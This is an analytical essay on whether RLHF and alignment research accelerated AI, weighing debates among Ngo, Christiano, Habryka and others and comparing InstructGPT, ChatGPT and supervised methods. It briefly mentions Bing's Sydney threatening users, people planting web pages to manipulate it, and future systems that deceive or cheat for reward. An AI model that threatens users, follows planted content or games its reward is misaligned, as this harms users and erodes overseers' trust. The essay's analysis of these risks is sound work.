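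Elsewhere, Ngo is more confident than his evidence allows. People at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer path to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning. Ngo reasons that anyone who feared reinforcement learning should not have added it to language models, so he takes the use of RLHF as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. But RLHF makes limited changes to a model that has already learned from human text, so someone could accept it and still fear an agent that learned everything by pursuing rewards in a simulated world.

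Habryka is also suspicious because the original version of Christiano's retrospective did not mention ChatGPT, a strange omission from an essay about the impact of RLHF published in January 2023. Christiano did discuss ChatGPT at length when Habryka raised it in the comments. This suggests that Christiano had an answer, though he may not have thought the question important enough to raise himself.

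A commenter pointed out that Christiano and Jacob Hilton later left OpenAI for a small organisation doing theoretical alignment research, a surprising move for people chasing prestige. Ngo replied that a few years at a leading company bring most of the prestige, so leaving does not conflict much with his explanation. If his explanation fits both staying and leaving, neither is much evidence for it.

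Ngo wants the community to treat people as rationalising whenever they appeal to hypothetical outcomes that are very hard to evaluate, unless they have shown a lot of integrity, for instance by criticising an employer. His critic in that exchange agreed that rationalisation was common but saw no good alternative to reasoning about hypothetical outcomes. The critic preferred that people predict the effects of their work as best they could, because a strict rule would demand too much conformity and exclude too many useful projects.

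### No credit for holding back

Jan Kulveit, who works with the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, thought Ngo underestimated how hard it is to follow his advice. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," he wrote in the comments on *What just happened?*. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to think, as people do with pen and paper, and building harnesses, the software around a model that lets it carry out longer tasks. They considered these easy advances, so they published nothing and went on with theoretical work. Kulveit believes that if the group had pursued the ideas, it would have become larger, richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping staff and raising money until its funding improved in 2026.

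Kulveit made a similar point about Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee whom Ngo praises for integrity. Kokotajlo became widely known by joining OpenAI, leaving and then warning the public. A more far-sighted person, Kulveit argued, would never have joined, and hardly anyone would have noticed. He added that this is partly true of Ngo too, whose readers pay attention because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

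Ngo accepted that his past should make people more sceptical of him and of the strategy he recommends. But he thought a community that learned to reward restraint would achieve more in the long run, even if it stayed smaller. It isn't clear how a community could reward restraint, since anyone can claim to have kept a brilliant idea secret. One commenter suggested publishing an encrypted fingerprint of each idea and revealing the idea once others had found it. Another had considered this and decided that proving an idea was good would take too much writing, and perhaps experiments.

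Kulveit's point helps explain the pattern Ngo describes without assuming that anyone was dishonest. If researchers who publish useful methods gain jobs and influence while those who hold back struggle to get funding, the first group will come to define the field. Alignment researchers would then seem to have chosen capabilities work as a group, even if many of them had refused to do it.

### Whether they made things worse

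Marks told Ngo that his own policy was much the same as Christiano's and Leike's, and that he should change course if they had made things worse. He did not think *What just happened?* had shown that they had. Ngo had listed the ways in which alignment research increased the commercial value of AI, and seemed to assume that its benefits were close to zero. Marks thought almost any progress on alignment would help companies sell AI, so evidence of acceleration alone could not show whether the work had made things worse. He also thought AI could easily have turned out worse, for example by becoming just as capable without producing reasoning that people can read.

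Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of them to luck. He declined to weigh the harms against the benefits because he thought nobody could reliably estimate what would have happened otherwise. This leaves him with a weaker conclusion than his title and tone suggest. He can argue that researchers reasoned badly and greatly advanced capabilities while intending to advance alignment, but he can't show that the world would be safer if they had done something else.

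Commenters also disagreed about what to compare the safety community's record with. One thought alignment would probably be further along, at the present level of capability, if everyone in the community had refused to do capabilities work. Another called this too demanding a test of "pessimization", which should mean doing worse than if the community had done nothing, and thought that by that standard the community had probably helped.

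Marks compared himself to an engineer who improves the targeting of weapons to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes an army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison but thought it supported his own side. He argued that if people trying to prevent a war spend their time on better weapons, nobody can tell which of them are still trying to prevent it. Marks said one test of his own work was whether he would want every AI developer to know about it. He acknowledged that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his team's work makes models more commercially valuable and colleagues might object to sharing it.

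By the end of the discussion, Ngo had softened his claims about RLHF and said he was not confident what would have happened without it. Another commenter brought up Yudkowsky's approval of the 2020 summarisation paper. Yudkowsky liked that Stiennon and colleagues expected their method to break down under too much optimisation and then measured when it did, which he considered unprecedented at the time. A reply, apparently from Ngo, called this surprising and said it made him somewhat more inclined to see the work as "a reasonable bet at the time".

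## How much of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback

The commercial case against RLHF depends on the claim that RLHF contributed a lot to ChatGPT's success. Habryka called RLHF approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and Ngo also thinks it mattered a great deal to ChatGPT's appeal. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only on examples of good conversations. If he is right, OpenAI could have caused much the same boom with that older and simpler method.

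The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release. UBS's analysts could not recall a faster-growing consumer internet application in the previous 20 years.

RLHF was one of several possible causes of ChatGPT's success. ChatGPT had a stronger base model than GPT-3, and OpenAI had trained it on example conversations before any reinforcement learning. Anyone could use it for free in a chat window. Most of the public had also missed two years of progress in language models and discovered it all at once.

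### ChatGPT's ancestors

ChatGPT's base model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. According to its announcement of the chatbot, OpenAI adapted the InstructGPT method to conversation. Trainers wrote example dialogues and could consult a model's suggestions as they did so. The team mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT data, converted to dialogue format. To collect comparisons, it picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then ran reinforcement learning, and repeated the process several times.

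OpenAI said the dialogue format let ChatGPT answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and reject inappropriate requests, and it credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs". ChatGPT's credits also include at least eight of the InstructGPT paper's 20 authors.

The announcement does not mention ChatGPT's other predecessor, WebGPT. According to *What just happened?*, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher who was on the team around that time described it as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already answered questions and learned from human feedback, but its web browsing was unreliable, and ChatGPT did not include it. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the credits, which begin with John Schulman and include Jacob Hilton, both of whom had worked on WebGPT.

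WebGPT also shows that developers can use human feedback without reinforcement learning. In the project's 2021 paper, Reiichiro Nakano and his co-authors trained GPT-3 to imitate people browsing the web. They then had it write several answers to each question and kept the one that scored highest on a reward model trained on human comparisons. They also trained versions with reinforcement learning against the reward model, but the best-performing version didn't use it.

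Human feedback therefore went into both of ChatGPT's ancestors. But OpenAI might have succeeded without RLHF, so judging how much it contributed also requires comparing models.

### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

OpenAI sold access to two GPT-3.5 models that differed mainly in their fine-tuning. The older one, text-davinci-002, was available by March 2022. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reported the release of the newer one, text-davinci-003, which came out on 28 November, two days before ChatGPT.

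Many people had assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected this after OpenAI published a description of its training methods. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model-written answers that labellers had scored seven out of seven. It trained the newer text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model, the full method in the InstructGPT paper. The correction also undermined some early evidence about RLHF's side effects, because the original, widely read essay had attributed the narrow range of text-davinci-002's answers to RLHF.

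OpenAI had hinted at this in a footnote to *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), its announcement of InstructGPT, which said that the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different training method". *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* later accused the company of deceiving its readers. A milder view in the same discussion was that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, but anyone who did not read its documentation very carefully could easily get the wrong impression.

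The most detailed published comparison of the two models is Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, which appeared the week ChatGPT was released. Scale sells data-labelling services and had supplied OpenAI with human feedback for the new model, so it had some reason to want RLHF to look good. In its main test, both models classified 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral.

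With four worked examples in the prompt, the supervised model classified 91.6% of the reviews correctly and the RLHF model 87.2%. The difference of 11 reviews could be chance. Without any examples, the RLHF model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the supervised model's, and about equal to the supervised model's with them. Scale also asked the models to explain their classifications. In a sample of 100, its raters preferred the RLHF model's explanation about 75% of the time, even though only the supervised model had an example to follow.

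On this task, RLHF seems to have made an existing ability easier to use without adding to it. A programmer who knew how to write a prompt with worked examples would have gained nothing. But most people who tried ChatGPT had never written such a prompt and typed a question instead, so a benefit limited to inexperienced users may have been worth a lot to OpenAI.

Scale also found that the RLHF model wrote about 65% more text in response to the same prompts. When asked to summarise an article in one sentence, it used 42 words on average, compared with 23 for the older model. OpenAI reported the same problem in ChatGPT and attributed it partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive. Human raters may therefore have preferred RLHF models partly because their answers were longer.

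Experienced users often thought the difference was small. One who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year saw a great improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, but a much less clear one from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. The first improvement combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and a better base model, because text-davinci-002 was built on GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-3.

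The second step doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, so it is risky to attribute the whole gap to RLHF. OpenAI said it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so the newer model may have had better data. It may also have benefited from other improvements, such as a little extra training on ordinary text with a different objective.

The gap may also understate the value of human feedback, because labellers had rated the model-written answers in text-davinci-002's training data, so both models learned from human judgements. Some researchers would even count FeedME as a form of RLHF. The comparison helps estimate how much reinforcement learning added beyond copying the answers people liked best, but measuring the full contribution of human feedback would require a third GPT-3.5 model trained without any ratings.

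### What InstructGPT's win over GPT-3 shows

*What just happened?* rejects Christiano's claim about supervised training because labellers preferred a small InstructGPT model to a much larger GPT-3 model. Ngo mistakenly says that the larger model had gone through supervised fine-tuning, citing a chart in the InstructGPT paper.

The mistake comes from the chart, which shows how often labellers preferred each model's answers to those of a supervised model with 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues chose that model as the baseline because its performance was near the middle of the group. The small InstructGPT beat a different model of the same size, plain GPT-3, which is also on the chart. Ouyang and colleagues state that GPT-3 and InstructGPT have the same architecture and that, apart from size, they differ only in InstructGPT's fine-tuning on human data. Supervised fine-tuning uses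 human data, so GPT-3 can't have had it.

The result is still impressive, because the small model also beat GPT-3 when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. But Christiano denied only that reinforcement learning added much to imitation, not that training a model to be an assistant was useful. The relevant comparison is with a supervised model of the same size, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to that model 73% of the time. That is a substantial preference, but it does not show that RLHF improved the model as much as a hundredfold increase in size would have.

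Ngo could have made a better argument from the summarisation work of 2020, in which people rated a model trained with RLHF above a supervised model ten times as large. That is the right comparison, although summarising Reddit posts is a much narrower task than answering whatever the public asks.

Ngo mentions another caveat from Beth Barnes, founder of the AI evaluation organisation METR, who thought the result was probably inflated because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on judgements from the same labellers who evaluated it. Ouyang and colleagues had checked for this with a second group of labellers who supplied no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The second group came from the same contracting firms, so its preferences are weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer. The team also tried prompts that customers had written for plain GPT-3,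 in case the usual prompts favoured InstructGPT, and the results did not change significantly.

Demis Hassabis's remark to Mallaby that a real chatbot needed RLHF is similarly ambiguous. Just before it, he had said that "the raw networks", meaning base models, "were not that compelling to talk to". His experience with Sparrow is good evidence that a base model was not enough, but his comparison leaves out supervised fine-tuning, the alternative Christiano had in mind.

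The InstructGPT paper also compared sources of supervised data. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two public collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labellers rated both models below one fine-tuned on OpenAI's own demonstrations, which covered only about 13,000 prompts. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%.

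The academic datasets contained many questions with short, checkable answers. But about 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers asked the model to write something or suggest ideas, and only about 18% involved classification or question answering. A ChatGPT trained only with supervised learning would have needed demonstrations of what the public wanted, and OpenAI had those partly because its alignment team had spent two years collecting them.

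### Later comparisons

The best-known later evidence for Christiano's view is *LIMA* (2023), in which Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta and several universities fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. They used no reinforcement learning or reward model. Human evaluators judged its answers as good as or better than text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases.

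LIMA shows that a small amount of good supervised data can produce a competitive assistant. It doesn't show that RLHF added nothing to text-davinci-003, because the two models were built on different base models and Zhou and colleagues did not apply RLHF to theirs. LIMA also came out six months after ChatGPT, when developers had a much clearer idea of what a good chatbot's answers looked like.

Practitioners still value supervised training highly. *Lecture 2*, which accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, calls it "extremely powerful", says that 1,000 to 10,000 good examples can be enough in a particular field, and advises developers to test how well it works before trying anything else. It also says that countless specialised models use only supervised training. However, a specialised model has a narrower job than ChatGPT, and its users are less likely to try to make it produce output that would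 embarrass its developer.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, is better controlled. They trained the same model with supervised training and with reinforcement learning on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules. What the model learned through reinforcement learning carried over to the new rules, whereas supervised training mostly taught it the rules it had already seen. But the reward came from a program that checked the answers, so the experiment concerns reinforcement learning in general and can't settle how much human preferences contributed to ChatGPT in 2022.

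### The chat window and the public's surprise

In January 2021, OpenAI began offering customers an early version of InstructGPT trained only on demonstrations. It made the InstructGPT models its default a year later and released text-davinci-002 within a few months. Programmers and businesses used all these models, but none became a public sensation.

A participant in a later online debate took this as evidence that RLHF had little to do with the boom. Instruction-following versions of GPT-3.5 were already available through OpenAI's developer site, the Playground, and had not taken off. The participant thought ChatGPT succeeded because its interface was far more intuitive. Christiano similarly thought that people had not appreciated the progress since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, and that a chatbot designed for ordinary users revealed all of it at once.

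Not every early user agreed. One had generated dialogues with text-davinci-002 and run several small Turing tests, in which people try to tell a machine from a person, with unimpressive results. This user tried ChatGPT on the day of its release and very quickly found it better at conversation. Another, who had been experimenting with GPT-3 the month before, found the two interfaces about equally convenient but was impressed that ChatGPT kept track of a conversation for longer. An outside experiment suggested that it could take account of 8,192 tokens of text. This longer context is another possible cause of ChatGPT's success, and it has no obvious connection with RLHF.

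The main systems differed in several ways at once:

| System | Available from | Base model | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | GPT-3 | No | Developer site |
| text-davinci-002 | By March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | No | Developer site |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Yes | Developer site |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Yes | Free chat window |
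| Bing's chatbot | February 2023 | GPT-4 | Unconfirmed | Chat window with web search |

Text-davinci-003 is the fairest test of how much the chat interface mattered, because it had RLHF but no chat window. However, it was available for only two days before ChatGPT gave the public a better way to use much the same technology, so its failure to cause a boom is weak evidence that the interface made the difference. The earlier text-davinci-002 was available for at least eight months, but it lacked both RLHF and a chat window, so nobody can tell which of the two it needed.

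To measure how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success, OpenAI would have had to release a free chatbot built on GPT-3.5 and fine-tuned only on examples of good conversations, which it never did. Habryka thought Microsoft had accidentally run nearly the same experiment.

### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, internally named Sydney, to its search engine, Bing. Within days Sydney had insulted and threatened some users. Habryka argued that it had gone through the next best thing to RLHF, supervised training on chat transcripts, and that the result was "economically unviable". On this reading, RLHF made chatbots commercially viable.

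Microsoft had not said that Sydney was trained without RLHF. Habryka relied on a guess by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, and made his argument conditional on the guess being correct. *What just happened?* drops the condition and says that Sydney "wasn't trained with RLHF".

Even if the guess was right, Sydney was a poor example of supervised training. Branwen himself thought Microsoft had trained it badly. Another participant in the discussion agreed and pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, which text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, a chatbot Google had developed by early 2022, tended not to do. Neither of those models had RLHF, so if they behaved better than Sydney, the lack of RLHF can't fully explain Sydney's behaviour.

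Sydney also had a harder task than ChatGPT. It could search the web, and some users tried to plant pages that would make it say something strange. And it ran on a different base model, GPT-4, as Microsoft confirmed in March.

Habryka accepted that poor data might explain Sydney's failures, though he was sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would remain substantially more catastrophic than ChatGPT's. That would have been a better test than Sydney's first weeks, because it would have given supervised training a fair chance. Sydney shows that a capable model with a chat window and enormous publicity could still embarrass its owner, but it is only weak evidence that the lack of RLHF was the reason.

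### Average answers and damaging answers

Sydney's failures draw attention to how well a training method avoids bad answers, which most of these comparisons leave out. One participant in the debate guessed that RLHF had only a modest advantage over supervised fine-tuning at producing good answers, but a larger one at avoiding bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about avoiding bad answers. Habryka thought the same, and said that controversial remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought their biggest problem was that the underlying models were far weaker.

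Tests of average quality are almost useless for detecting rare failures. ChatGPT had about 13 million visitors a day in January 2023. Suppose one model gives a scandalous answer to one visitor in 10,000 and another to one in a million. Scale's 250 reviews would probably catch neither failure, and the two models might receive identical ratings for quality. With ChatGPT's audience, the first would produce about 1,300 scandalous answers a day and the second about 13. Branwen argued that a small difference in accuracy between the two text-davinci models on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of which one a company could safely expose to people trying to make it misbehave.

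Whether RLHF reduced such failures in ChatGPT is harder to establish. OpenAI said in its announcement that it did, but gave no figures and no comparison with a supervised version. The company also used a separate program to warn about or block some unsafe content, so users saw the combined effect of the model and that program.

InstructGPT provides less support than one might expect. OpenAI checked the model's answers to customers' prompts for sexual or violent content, insults to protected groups and encouragement of abuse, and found no significant improvement over GPT-3, whose rate was equally low. OpenAI also tested both models on prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, and InstructGPT's advantage disappeared when the prompts did not ask for respectful answers. Human raters judged the supervised model the least toxic but liked its answers least, perhaps because many were very short or broken.

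OpenAI let InstructGPT comply with harmful requests and planned to work on refusals later. ChatGPT refused many such requests, so OpenAI must have changed something between the two. It could have taught refusals through the new demonstrations, the rankings or both, but it did not specify which in the announcement.

RLHF has a plausible advantage here over learning from good examples alone. When labellers rank a threatening reply last, the reward model learns to score similar replies low, and reinforcement learning then makes them less likely. FeedME only leaves such replies out of the training data. LIMA's results are consistent with this advantage but don't prove it. Zhou and colleagues included only 13 safety-related examples, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. That is good for so little data, but a company with millions of users could not tolerate failing on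 one in five sensitive requests.

### Which claims hold up

Besides RLHF, ChatGPT had a better base model than GPT-3, training on dialogues and a free chat window, so Habryka's statement that RLHF was approximately the only difference between the two is wrong. ChatGPT's success is good evidence that the public wanted an assistant that followed instructions. A base model could not have met that demand however convenient its interface, so some training on human demonstrations or judgements was probably necessary.

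Reinforcement learning improved on supervised fine-tuning, but the measured gain in ordinary answers was moderate. Christiano claimed that training on good dialogues alone would have had a very similar effect. This is plausible if the effect depended on the average quality of answers, but much less so if OpenAI needed unusually reliable behaviour before it would release the chatbot to everyone. No published comparison from the time measured rare failures in two chatbots that differed only in their use of RLHF.

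How much of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback depends on what OpenAI would have done instead. Its work on human feedback made an enormous difference compared with releasing a base model, but reinforcement learning may have made a fairly small one compared with releasing a well-trained supervised model. Assigning RLHF a percentage of the success would be a mistake. If a cooperative model and an easy interface were both necessary, removing either would have eliminated most of the success, so nearly all the credit could go to either one.

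The second comparison does not entirely clear the safety researchers, because the supervised alternative was partly their work too. OpenAI's alignment team collected the demonstrations and ratings for InstructGPT, and ChatGPT reused that data. But by 2021 other researchers had independently trained language models, FLAN and T0, to follow instructions. Those models were worse at what OpenAI's customers wanted, but the basic idea did not depend on RLHF or on OpenAI's alignment team.

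## How much sooner progress came because of it

Even if RLHF accounted for most of ChatGPT's success, its inventors may have accelerated AI very little, because someone else might have developed it a few months later. Anyone who claims they accelerated AI has to estimate when others would have done the same work.

If RLHF was necessary for ChatGPT, and if without OpenAI's team another company would have launched an equally good chatbot in May 2023, then the team's work started the boom six months sooner. It probably brought dangerous AI closer by less than that, because chips and base models would have kept improving in the meantime. If another company would have been ready by November 2022 anyway, the team's work sped up neither, however much the method mattered.

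### From dollars to weeks

In early 2023, Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as roughly $10 billion of extra investment, by setting Google against Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He expected most of this to come from money that Google redirected internally and money that went to the rest of the industry.

Christiano called the figure "totally unreasonable". He argued that if Habryka gave similar credit to GPT-3, Google's decisions and every other major cause, the total would far exceed the actual variation in AI investment. Christiano later noticed that this objection was too strong, because the effects of independent causes combine by adding their squares. If investment typically differs from its expected level by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each could account for the difference, since 100 × 10² = 100².

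Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing when they compared totals. Habryka estimated all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including large companies' internal spending, though he was very unsure of the upper end. That made his $10 billion 2–5% of the total, which Christiano said he could probably accept. Another commenter thought the total was too high, because a large company spending $50 billion in a year would need about 55,000 people, assuming $300,000 salaries and two dollars of capital for every dollar of pay. The commenter guessed that all the major companies together spent closer to $50 billion. That would make the $10 billion 20% of the total, although a smaller total is also a reason to doubt the $10 billion.

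Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. A simple model gives a similar answer. If investment doubles every year, a lasting increase of 2–5% puts it ahead of schedule by

$$\log_2(1.02) \approx 0.029 \text{ years} \approx 10 \text{ days} \quad\text{to}\quad \log_2(1.05) \approx 0.070 \text{ years} \approx 26 \text{ days}$$

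Progress also depends on skilled people and ideas, which money can't buy as quickly, so the real effect should be smaller.

Overall, Christiano thought AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka's estimate was closer to eight to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and so would speed it up three to five times as much per dollar. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies enormously, which raised his average. He admitted to "huge uncertainty" about how much different kinds of AI spending matter.

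Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. That would make RLHF responsible for at least $5 billion of his estimated $10 billion and at least four to eight of his estimated eight to 16 weeks. Halving Christiano's estimate would give half a week to two weeks, but he would not accept the halving because he thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Neither man gave these halved figures himself.

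### Christiano's estimate for himself

Long after publishing his retrospective, Christiano added a footnote about his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He would "wildly guess" that this work put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

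He wrote that this should not be dismissed. But he did not think that bringing a public awakening like ChatGPT's forward by a week did major harm, partly because so little work to reduce the risks was happening in an average week of 2018. If every later event also moves forward by a week, people lose one of those early weeks and keep the later ones, when many more of them are working on the problem. This argument holds only if the later period stays the same length.

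A commenter on *What just happened?* gave a much larger estimate and thought the AI safety community as a whole had brought AI forward by two to four years at most. The commenter set this limit because unrelated organisations had begun scaling up machine learning as early as 2012.

| Who made the estimate | What it leaves out of history | How much later AI would have come |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017–2020 | A few days |
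| Christiano | ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's release | 8–16 weeks |
| Arithmetic from Habryka's figures | RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | At least 4–8 weeks |
| Commenter | The whole AI safety community | At most 2–4 years |

These estimates are all guesses, and they measure different things. Christiano's estimate of a few days assumes that Irving, Amodei and the others would have continued without him, so the figure for the whole RLHF team should be larger. The estimate of four to eight weeks is for a world with neither RLHF nor a substitute, so the team's figure should be smaller if someone else would have supplied one. Someone who accepts Habryka's numbers could therefore still conclude that the inventors sped up progress by only days.

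### Who else was building it

Christiano expected the difference to be small because he thought safety researchers generally do little to speed up AI. They are a small fraction of the people in the field, they are not trying to speed it up, and adding people to a crowded field brings diminishing returns. One critic objected that most machine learning researchers are not pursuing AGI either, and that both GPT and RLHF had begun as alignment strategies. Christiano replied that this was false of GPT. Language researchers at Google had introduced the transformer, the neural network design GPT uses, and Radford had introduced GPT's training method at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to alignment. The critic accepted the correction. RLHF is still an exception to Christiano's general claim, since safety researchers did develop it for language models.

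Christiano also said he had never seriously doubted that someone would think of using reinforcement learning on language models, based on conversations with people at OpenAI before he started on RLHF. If the field had not adopted RLHF, he thought the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. But his evidence, including his example of Schulman, came from OpenAI. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano had not influenced, and nobody in the exchange named one.

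Anthropic does not qualify, because Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded it.

DeepMind looks more independent, but it had taken part in the 2017 paper. According to *What just happened?*, a few people there were already combining human feedback with language in 2018 and 2019, using human feedback and imitation to train characters in virtual worlds to follow written instructions. Leike, Ngo and Miljan Martic did some of this work on the safety team, and a larger group later took up the approach.

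DeepMind had the method before Irving arrived, but its leaders had little interest in large language models. Hassabis thought language was of limited value without experience of the physical world. Irving argued that language already contains what people have learned from such experience. He went on to lead work on Sparrow, an RLHF chatbot that Ngo considers important for the later development of Google's Gemini models. Sparrow shows that a second company could reproduce OpenAI's result, but it needed one of the people who had produced it the first time. Staff also moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, as Leike did.

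Google's LaMDA is the best example of a chatbot developed outside these teams, and by early 2022 it still did not use RLHF. This supports Habryka's view, because a rich company with strong reasons to want a good chatbot had not adopted a published method. It also partly supports Christiano's, because Google had made considerable progress with other methods.

Habryka argued that if RLHF had been inevitable, more companies would have adopted it in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his point. But once OpenAI had published the method in 2017, nobody had to invent it again, so the lack of independent inventors after that is weak evidence of how many there would have been without the paper. The basic idea had independent origins in TAMER and in the European work on preferences, so the main uncertainty is who would have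 made it work on language models, and when.

Chain-of-thought prompting gives a rough idea of how long a useful technique can go unnoticed. Conjecture says it took a few years to spread. Ngo says that Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, knew about it more than a year before it became mainstream and kept fairly quiet for fear of accelerating AI. The pressure on EleutherAI not to publicise a technique also concerned chain-of-thought prompting, not RLHF.

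If RLHF had gone unnoticed for a similar time, others might still have had it ready by 2022, because the original team started five years before ChatGPT. But turning the idea into a product was slow. Christiano planned to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, and later judged that his schedule had been about two and a half times too optimistic. OpenAI did not put the method into its main product until January 2022. Some of that time was spent waiting for better language models, which a team that started later would not have had to do.

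ChatGPT itself was easier to replace, since Anthropic had a usable chatbot that it was holding back and DeepMind had Sparrow. Christiano thought the public would have discovered how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. He preferred to ask how much investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long, rather than treat $10 billion as money that would otherwise never have arrived. If ChatGPT added $10 billion a year and GPT-4 would have had the same effect, the extra spending by any date after GPT-4's release is only about $3 billion.

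All these substitutes came from OpenAI or from companies that employed its former staff. They show that a chatbot would have come out soon even if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, but not how long it would have taken if the safety researchers at all three companies had not worked on RLHF, which is what we would need to know to judge those researchers as a group.

### If the work was inevitable

The critic who raised GPT's origins also argued to Christiano that his work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. Habryka similarly complained that RLHF's advocates wanted it both ways.

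Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most science and engineering only has effects of this kind. By the critic's reasoning, scaling up language models would make no difference to AGI either, because companies would eventually have scaled them up for other reasons. He added that if RLHF did speed up AI, one still has to weigh that downside against the benefits, since nearly everything worth doing, including LessWrong, has some bad effects.

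This is a good answer to the dilemma as the critic put it, because replaceability is a matter of degree. If others would have developed RLHF two years later, Christiano's team gave both safety researchers and companies two extra years with the method, and he can't count only the safety researchers' gain. A commenter on *What just happened?* called it "accounting fraud" to count only the good effects as a difference the researcher made.

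The benefits and downsides need not be equal, though. Safety researchers can use a method as soon as it works in the laboratory, while companies gain little from it until they have a product to sell. The early years were therefore the best time to do the work, as Christiano argued. But he acknowledged that most of the follow-up research failed on the models available then, so the head start was worth less than he had expected. The commercial benefit came later and was much larger.

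### The overhang argument

Christiano also thought the harm from speeding up progress was small because of overhangs, where an early delay leads to faster progress later. In one of his examples, AI able to transform society first appears when the largest training runs cost $1 billion. Companies could then quickly spend ten times as much, and their systems would improve abruptly. If such AI first appears when training runs already cost $10 billion, companies have already made that increase and would need to spend $100 billion to repeat it. Christiano thought the second scenario was significantly better.

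He expected most useful safety work to happen in the late period when AI is nearly dangerous, because researchers could then study systems that really did deceive people or cheat to get a reward. Speeding up early progress therefore involves a trade. Suppose it brings forward the start of the late period by $a$ weeks and the end by $b$ weeks. People lose $a$ weeks of early preparation and gain $a - b$ weeks with nearly dangerous systems. If each late week is worth $k$ early ones, they come out ahead when

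$$k(a - b) > a$$

If the late period starts eight weeks sooner and ends six weeks sooner, the early period loses eight weeks and the late period gains two. Each late week must then be worth more than four early weeks to justify the loss. If the late period also ends eight weeks sooner, it gains no time to make up for the loss.

Christiano did not claim that RLHF passed this test. He thought the effects of overhangs would "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF, which implies that some benefit would remain. He was conceding that RLHF did slight harm, judging by overhangs alone.

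The late period ends less than $a$ weeks sooner only if something else, such as a shortage of chips, still limits the pace. Ngo objects that people in the safety community have found reasons to relieve nearly every shortage. In *What just happened?*, he mentions AI governance specialists who considered starting a Europe-wide AI project and safety advocates in Washington who worked on visas for AI researchers. His most striking example is Situational Awareness, the investment fund of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who once worked on OpenAI's superalignment team. The fund put $400 million into overcoming a bottleneck in chip production. One reader objected to this example because Aschenbrenner openly wants the United States to race ahead. Ngo replied that Aschenbrenner had been squarely in the safety camp at OpenAI.

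These people had various motives, and Ngo doesn't show that they all relied on the overhang argument. But his objection doesn't depend on their motives, because relieving a shortage removes the limit either way. Ngo grants that in some sense nobody can refute the overhang argument, because its defenders can always imagine a history that went worse. For practical purposes he considers it dead, now that so many safety researchers take seriously the possibility that AI software could improve rapidly without extra hardware.

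Conjecture had a different objection, which applies even if early work does slow later progress. It argued that developers have no theory that predicts which abilities are safe in which models. GPT-5 might be harmless alone but dangerous when combined with techniques discovered on GPT-3. Once researchers draw an ability out of today's models, developers can build it into the next model from the start. Conjecture compared each advance to rolling a die weighted more heavily towards catastrophe each time.

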